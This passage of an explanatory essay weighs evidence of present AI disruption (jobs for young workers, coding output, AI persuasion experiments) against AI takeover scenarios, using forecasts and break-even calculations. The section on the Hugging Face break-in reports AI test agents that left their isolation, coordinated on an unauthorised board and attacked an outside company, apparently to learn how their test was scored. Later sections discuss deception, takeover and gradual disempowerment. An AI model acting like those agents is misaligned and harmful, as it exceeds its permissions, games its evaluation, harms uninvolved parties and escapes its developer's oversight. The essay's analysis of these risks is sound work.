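- **Judge:** She chooses one person, a named sceptic chooses another, and those two choose a third. The majority's ruling is final.
- **Probabilities:** 10% by the end of 2028, 30% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060. The remaining 20% covers later dates and never.
- **Conditions:** The figures assume that no leading company stops its largest training runs for more than three months before 2031. She gives a 25% chance that one will, and in that case puts AGI by 2030 at 10%.
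- **Early indicator:** If AI can do four-week office assignments as well as a professional by the end of 2027, her 30% rises to 72%. If it can't, it falls to 16%.

Her overall chance of AGI by 2030 is 25% (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10%). The judges can score this forecast even if companies slow down. If she updates the list every month, her probabilities for fixed dates will also supply data for Augenblick and Rabin's test. She would need judges who will still be available in 2060, or an organisation that can replace them. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" that could rule on questions with no other source of an answer.

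Forecasters already publish parts of such a list. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a milestone, a judge and probabilities for several dates, and could add indicators by asking members which events would change their forecasts and by how much. The AI Futures Project publishes detailed probabilities and a condition, but still has to define what counts as a "substantial" slowdown.

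## How much social disruption has AI caused without AGI?

Even a well-worded forecast of AGI can take years to settle, but researchers can already measure some effects of present AI. If firms hire fewer young programmers this year than last, that is disruption, though researchers still have to show that AI caused it. An experiment in which an AI out-argues champion debaters shows a capability rather than disruption, because the capability may or may not affect anyone outside the experiment. A manager's guess about hiring in 2028 is only a projection.

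### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows firms that used ADP throughout January 2021 to June 2026, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could in principle do. Software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed group, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

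Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to get help with them.

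A 19% gap is large for the people affected, but it barely changes total employment. Employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4% across all ages, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The two most exposed groups included about 57% of young workers in 2022, so a 21-point difference in growth equals about 12% of that age group's jobs. Workers of that age held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, so even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be about 0.9% of the total, and some of the people who would have filled them found other work.

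Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap between the most and least exposed groups. Exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates, and accounting for this halves the estimated gap, from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduate jobs, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. If AI did hurt them for that reason, accounting for education would hide part of its effect.

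The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP sample but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a gap small enough to be due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a research summary by the same economists, reports that the mismatch is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and attributes part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

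In a more recent update, published on 21 October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that the declines for young workers in exposed jobs are deepening. But AI doesn't seem to be the only cause. Over the past year, employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the most exposed occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed, where AI can do little of the work. The contrast was clearer for young men, whose employment fell by 3.1% in the most exposed occupations and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed. The lab also thinks the declines before 2024 probably had causes other than AI.

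### Remote work as a rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, the economists Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that studies like this one may attribute the effects of working from home to AI. Junior staff who work remotely are harder to supervise and may learn more slowly, which makes them less attractive to hire. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the ones that AI can help with. When Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by exposure to remote work and by exposure to AI, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77.

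One study examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. In a model that included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

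The timing also suggests that something other than AI started the decline. The junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Joshua Mask, in a study described by Temple University (2026), found lower pay among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

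But an early start doesn't explain why the gap in the ADP data kept widening until 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that accounting for remote work reduced their estimate only from 18 points to 15. When they analyzed the payroll data with a method as close as possible to Lambert and Schindler's, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements instead of payroll records.

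Both explanations could be partly right. Forked Lightning suggests remote work made AI easier to use by splitting office jobs into tasks that people could send to one another by computer. A firm that already sends a junior employee written instructions can send similar instructions to an AI. Lambert and Schindler say their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and that AI could still have strong effects on the labour market.

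### Fewer openings without a spike in unemployment

Studies of unemployment show less disruption. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young workers both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so the institute thinks AI is probably not causing the weak job market.

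These findings are compatible with the 19% gap. Suppose 100 graduates look for work, and the number who find office jobs falls from 60 to 50. If nine of the ten who miss out take jobs in shops or care homes, unemployment rises by only one percentage point, although office employment has fallen by a sixth. Some of those nine may earn less than they had hoped.

Something similar seems to have happened in the ADP sample. Young people's employment grew in less exposed occupations, including home health care, so their total employment fell by only 2%.

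The payments firm Ramp and the research company Revelio Labs studied more than 21,000 American firms, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). They found that entry-level staff grew by 12% at the firms that spent most on AI, over the two years after those firms adopted it. This doesn't show that AI created those jobs, because a fast-growing firm can afford both more software and more staff. It could also be taking customers from firms that are cutting back.

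Young workers have found fewer openings in occupations exposed to AI, at least at firms like ADP's customers, but economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI. They disagree less about the future. The three economists NPR interviewed differed on AI's present effect but agreed that a major shift in employment was under way.

In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who on average expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, especially at entry level. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise because firms would need them to supervise the AI, but managers expected to hire fewer of them too. These are only expectations, and firms that plan to replace juniors may find that they can't. In an experiment within the survey, managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in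 place of a new junior when the work required judgement and knowledge of the firm.

### Much more code, somewhat more software

Total employment has changed so little partly because most American firms still report not using AI. In a Census Bureau survey, about 18% said they used it in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026, according to two August 2026 articles, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. The survey's first figure for AI use, from September 2023, was 3.7%, Employ America reports, though it may not be strictly comparable with the later ones.

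If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will reach half by the spring of 2031, but adoption could speed up or level off. The share is also a crude measure of AI's reach, because a bakery that once used a chatbot to write a menu could count as much as a bank that uses AI in every department.

Even where people use AI heavily, much of the extra activity doesn't turn into finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

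As in AI research, faster coding speeds up only part of the work. Someone still has to decide what the program should do, check the code, test it with users and fix what goes wrong. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast without changing anything else. The whole job then takes 77% as long (64% + 36% ÷ 2.8), so a team can make 30% more releases. Even if the code took no time at all, the team could make only 56% more. (The 36% is chosen to fit the study's result. The real share may be different, partly because 180% was the largest increase and partly because more coding activity doesn't always mean more useful code.)

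People have only so much time for new programs, which also limits downloads. If every developer releases more programs, many will compete for the same users. AI can therefore make programmers much more productive by one measure while their customers notice little difference.

By the same arithmetic, the effect could arrive suddenly. If AI also made the other steps twice as fast, the team could make 2.2 times as many releases as before AI, up from 1.3 times. Companies may see modest gains for years while people still do the slow steps, then a large gain once AI can do them too. The modest results so far are therefore good evidence about AI's effect up to 2026, but weaker evidence about its effect in 2028.

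### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, and Hugging Face was not part of the test. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

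Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then moved to contain them.

OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, US senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the company over the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

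The agents didn't need general intelligence or any plan to seize power to cause this harm. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked, rather than at stealing the answers. OpenAI could contain its agents once it knew what they had done, whereas people could not regain control in a takeover scenario. But the agents did act outside OpenAI's control, so the case matters to people worried about either present harms or a takeover.

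All 700 agents worked on one break-in, at Hugging Face, so their number indicates the scale of the coordination rather than the damage. The incident also shows what agents could do with a leading laboratory's resources when nobody noticed in time to stop them. To carry out similar attacks, criminals would need a comparable model and enough computing power to run it. They may get both before long, but a wave of such attacks is still a projection.

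### Winning arguments in an experiment

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people on whether AI could change people's minds more effectively than skilled humans. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner and then rated the proposal again. The partner was a human persuader, an AI persuader or, for comparison, an AI that talked about something unrelated. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

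The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved people compared with the unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift by humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
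| The same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. No individual did better than the AI's average.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the team made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims.

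The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, typically after ten months, though any effect that long after a 14-minute chat is notable. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision.

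A campaign would also have to get people to talk to its AI. If one adult in a hundred had such a conversation, and each was still 1.9 points more favourable ten months later, the average opinion across the country would move by about 0.02 points. If half of all adults did, it would move by almost one point. That might matter in a close vote, though a higher score on a 100-point scale does not necessarily change how someone votes. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, while most voters can ignore a message from a stranger.

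Some of these obstacles may shrink. People already talk to chatbots about politics without a campaign having to reach them, and repeated conversations might keep an opinion from fading, though the experiments didn't test this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange messages with voters. Those reports show that people are using AI this way, but measuring the harm would require estimating how many opinions or votes the messages changed, compared with what voters would have heard otherwise.

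## Can near-term disruption matter more than a takeover scenario?

AI agents have already broken into a company that had no part in their test, and young people are finding fewer openings in jobs that AI can help with. A takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people can't take back, hasn't happened and may never happen. Many people conclude that the harms already under way should come first. Their argument has four premises:

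1. AI can disrupt society without AGI.
2. People can observe the causes of this disruption and act on them now.
3. Takeover scenarios rest on dates and mechanisms that nobody can yet check.
4. Attention is limited, so time and money spent on one danger leave less for another.

One could conclude from these premises that disruption deserves priority in some decisions, such as how a company trains its staff. The claim that people should set takeover scenarios aside is much stronger. The weaker claim could hold even if takeover is the greater danger, because a hospital manager can do a lot about cyberattacks and almost nothing about superintelligence.

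An April 2026 essay in the Observer defended the weak conclusion. It told business leaders that the date of AGI is "the wrong variable to organize around", because the effects of existing AI would take more than a decade to work through companies and job markets even if all progress stopped. The essay didn't discuss takeover, and its main example depends on the date it dismisses. It warned that companies that automate junior work will later run short of experienced staff. But a company that stops training juniors will lose little if AI can do the senior work in three years, and may be left with nobody to run it if AI can't do that work until 2050.

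The journal *Nature* took the strong position in a 2023 editorial. In the headline, it urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and in the text it called stories about existential risk "fearmongering", according to Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*. (An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects.) Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise wanted to "focus our attention on problems of today" instead of science fiction.

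In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. If so, they write, risks such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press are "far more important" than catastrophic ones. But they don't tell governments to ignore catastrophe. They mostly recommend measures that would help even if they are wrong about AI, so their position is closer to the weak conclusion than to *Nature*'s.

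### What can people check now?

Few people dispute that AI can cause disruption without AGI, but its effects may be hard to separate from those of other causes. Economists can count the missing jobs for young workers, but they disagree about how many are due to AI and how many to remote work, so a policy could target the wrong cause and fail to bring the jobs back.

Takeover scenarios are also easier to investigate than the argument suggests. Many require AI to deceive its testers, exceed its permissions or cooperate with other AIs against people's wishes, and researchers can look for all of these behaviours today, even though nobody can check the predicted date. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated without permission. Neither shows that AI could keep power while people tried to switch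 it off.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It took further measurements to settle the question, so the example is a better argument for researching a speculative risk than for neglecting it.

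The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the distinction between speculative and non-speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as non-speculative, but forecasters disagree widely about its likelihood too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to take the erosion of social trust seriously, but the project points out that nobody has a precise model of how AI might cause it. Anyone who dismisses takeover for lack of such a model would also have to dismiss much of the expected disruption.

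### How much does distance matter?

If people discount future losses at 3% a year, a loss t years away counts for this share of its full size:

1 ÷ 1.03^t

After 25 years, the share is 48%, so moving a takeover from next year to the middle of the century only about halves its weight. Estimates of its probability can differ by a factor of ten or more, so discounting alone does little to settle whether near-term disruption matters more.

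Even a 3% discount rate may be too high for loss of life. People discount money partly because they expect to be richer later, but a death is no smaller a loss when the victim is richer. A loss 25 years away counts for 78% of its size at a rate of 1% a year and 18% at 7%.

The time left before AGI matters mainly because it changes what people can achieve. If AGI arrives in 2050 in a form nobody expects, safety research from 2026 may be useless. But researchers would also have 24 years to build on that research and correct their mistakes. In either case, the value of today's work depends on how much of the loss it would prevent.

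### When would work on takeover be worth more?

Imagine two programmes that cost the same. One is certain to avert 10% of a loss L caused by disruption. The other would avert 1% of a takeover loss of 1,000L, which has a probability p of occurring. They are equally valuable when:

0.10 × L = p × 0.01 × 1,000L

This gives p = 1%. If the chance of takeover is higher than that, the takeover programme does more good on average. The table changes one assumption at a time.

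| Assumption | Break-even probability of takeover |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1% |
| Takeover is 25 years away, discounted at 3% a year | 2.1% |
| The disruption programme averts 1% of its loss, not 10% | 0.1% |
| The takeover programme averts 0.1% of its loss, not 1% | 10% |
| The takeover programme averts 0.01% of its loss | 100% |
| The takeover loss is 100L | 10% |
| The takeover loss is 1,000,000L | 0.001% |

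*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the first AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If 5% is also the chance of takeover, the takeover programme is five times as valuable as the other programme under the original numbers. If it averts only 0.1% of the loss, it is half as valuable as the other programme. Its supporters therefore have to show both that the danger is real and that their programme works.

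The programme could also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting who can build powerful AI might make catastrophe more likely, because everyone would depend on a few companies and be exposed to their mistakes. If a programme has a 60% chance of averting 1% of the takeover loss and a 40% chance of adding 1% to it, it averts 0.2% of the loss on average, and the break-even probability rises to 5%.

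Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole method because there is no set of similar past events or precise model from which to estimate p. That is a good reason not to trust a single answer. But a government that funds only one of the programmes still acts as if p were on one side of the break-even point, even if it never states a number.

### Whose losses count?

If a takeover killed all eight billion people alive today, a ratio of 1,000 would make L equivalent to eight million deaths. That is far more harm than anyone has measured from AI so far. If L were equivalent to 80,000 deaths, the ratio would be 100,000 and the break-even probability would fall to 0.01%.

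Ethical views about future people can change the ratio much more. Some people think extinction is bad mainly for those who die, while others also count everyone who would have lived later. If 100 million people would otherwise be born every year for a million years, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives, or 12,500 times the present population. With L at eight million deaths, the break-even probability would be less than one in a million.

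A decision that depends on such a small probability is hard to trust, since nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of takeover from a one-in-a-billion chance. But the case for work on takeover doesn't depend on counting future people. At a 5% chance of takeover and a ratio of 1,000, that work is worth more than the disruption programme if it averts more than 0.2% of the loss.

A takeover might also leave everyone alive. How bad that would be depends on how well the AI treated people and how much they value deciding their own future. Someone who cares mainly about welfare could consider it much less bad than extinction, while someone who cares mainly about self-government might consider it nearly as bad.

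### Should people wait for proof?

Some forecasters think takeover could come soon. Zvi reports that Christiano, in his November 2026 interview with Patel, saw a potential takeover by AI within 6–12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Zvi thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that people will lose control of the future in 2027. Anyone who finds these dates plausible will reject an argument that treats takeover as a problem for later. But the dates are no easier to check than later ones, and Zvi says a good plan must also work if the crucial events don't come in 2027.

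*Nature*'s editorial appeared soon after AI scientists and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the signatories believed existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should immediately shut down their data centres. The companies kept going, but three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some training to improve safety. That is far from a shutdown, but it is some evidence that their leaders now see the danger as more urgent.

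Another reply is that if a loss would be irreversible, people must act before they have proof. Price and Connelly argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. The managers' target for the risk of catastrophic failure was 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed later estimated the real risk at about 1 in 100.

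The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people expected the virus to keep spreading exponentially. Others thought that predicting a disastrous pandemic required too many unproven assumptions, and by the time it was clear they were wrong, much of the time to prepare had passed. The project acknowledges that many feared disasters never happen, and gives the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as an example. It asks only that people act on their best estimate instead of assuming they are safe because the outcome is uncertain.

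Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units that has a 1% chance of occurring. Buying it now is worth 9 units on average (0.01 × 1,000 − 1). People who wait will buy it only if the danger turns out to be real, but the proof may come too late. If the chance that the proof comes in time is q, waiting is worth about 10q units, so waiting is better only when q is above about 90%.

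If the safeguard costs 8 units, buying it now yields a net benefit of only 2, and waiting is better once q is above about 20%. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument for cheap measures, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. It is a weaker argument for expensive ones, such as halting all frontier development, unless the danger is more likely than 1% or the proof will probably come too late.

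### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about limited attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

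The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in the first experiment they raised AI's perceived capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points. Participants in every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

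One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment, although all its participants were American, while half of those in the second were British.

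*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking these experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate both highly. A finance ministry with money for only ten inspectors has to divide them between the dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

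The AI Futures Project says that papers on present concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. When it wrote, most AI bills in American states also dealt with present concerns, and no bill on catastrophic misalignment had become law. These counts make it unlikely that fear of takeover had pushed present harms out of research or legislation. But we can't tell from them how much more attention present harms would have received without that fear, and we can learn little from them about private meetings between ministers and company heads.

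A related charge is that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and helps companies avoid regulation of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that such talk caused the investment, because the success of ChatGPT explains it more simply. It accepts that executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves, but they can do this whether or not they mention extinction.

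Campaigners who worry about takeover may do better by talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaign groups, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public action, while concern about AI rises when messages mention jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, attention to these harms could help build support for rules that also reduce the risk of takeover.

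### Could disruption itself lead to lost control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how disruption could turn into takeover without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. Companies produce things like coffee because people want them and have wages to spend.

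If AI does most work better and more cheaply, wages will shrink and companies will have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to reinforce this:

- Companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to faster rivals that don't.
- Workers and employers who expect automation will invest less in human skills, which will make automation more attractive.
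- States that live on taxes from AI profits will have less need of their citizens, and so less reason to represent them.
- Companies that gain from automation will use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the process.

In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI obey its developer wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to do so.

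The date of AGI still matters in this account. It needs no sudden jump in ability, but it does need AI that can replace people in almost every role, which is AGI or something close to it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People may also resist more effectively than Kulveit and colleagues expect, for example by voting for large income transfers while their votes still count.

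At least the economic part of the theory can be tested. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If it falls steadily as AI spreads, and households' other income doesn't make up for the loss, Kulveit and colleagues' theory will look much stronger. The shortfall in jobs for young workers is far too small to show that such a decline has begun.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, cyberattacks might leave banks and power companies fragile while fake videos destroy trust in officials. A power failure that people could once have handled might then set off a panic that nobody can stop.

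Kasirzadeh's route doesn't require AGI, but it is about as hard to test as a takeover scenario. Societies often absorb repeated shocks without collapsing, and she doesn't try to locate the critical threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about accumulating harms, but think the harms are unlikely to be existential.

If either route is possible, preventing disruption can also make a catastrophe less likely. In the earlier calculation, the disruption programme averted a loss of 0.1L. If it also reduced the chance of a 1,000L catastrophe by just 0.01 percentage points, it would avert another 0.1L on average. That would double the disruption programme's value and raise the break-even probability for the takeover programme from 1% to 2%.

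### Measures that help with both, and measures that don't

Experts' concerns about AI don't divide neatly into present harms and takeover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three types of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, while 23.5% chose concentration of power and 22.1% chose disinformation. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

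Protection against cyberattacks is useful whatever people think about AGI. A hospital with well-defended computers is safer from both criminals and an AI that escapes its developer's control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of defence to provide much of the protection against misaligned AI. The AI Futures Project replies that it would fail if the defenders relied on AI that was misaligned too.

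Both sides still want more openness from AI companies about their systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting and more international cooperation. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Incident reporting could help a company like Hugging Face learn sooner whose agents had attacked it, and give researchers evidence of how AI behaves when nobody is watching. *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly for giving governments the staff and institutions to respond to many possible futures, because nobody knows which abilities the most powerful AI will have.

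The sharpest conflict is over who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models, which anyone can download, because they increase competition and let schools, hospitals and small companies use AI to find their own security flaws. But nobody can recall a model after releasing it, so if it proved uncontrollable, every copy would be a danger. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies or governments makes it easier to monitor, but gives them more power over everyone else.

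The AI Futures Project thinks this conflict is exaggerated. It expects the largest companies to reach dangerous abilities long before open models do, so governments could regulate those companies and leave open models alone for now. It also argues that an agreement between countries to slow down would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. A slowdown would also give workers more time to adapt, though patients might wait longer for treatments that AI could help discover.

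In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals can misuse AI quickly, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise their work. But they think restrictions on access can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, because open models follow closely behind the best closed ones. They would rather governments focus on protecting hospitals and power grids. Someone who expects a takeover within a year could value a delay of a few months far more than they do.
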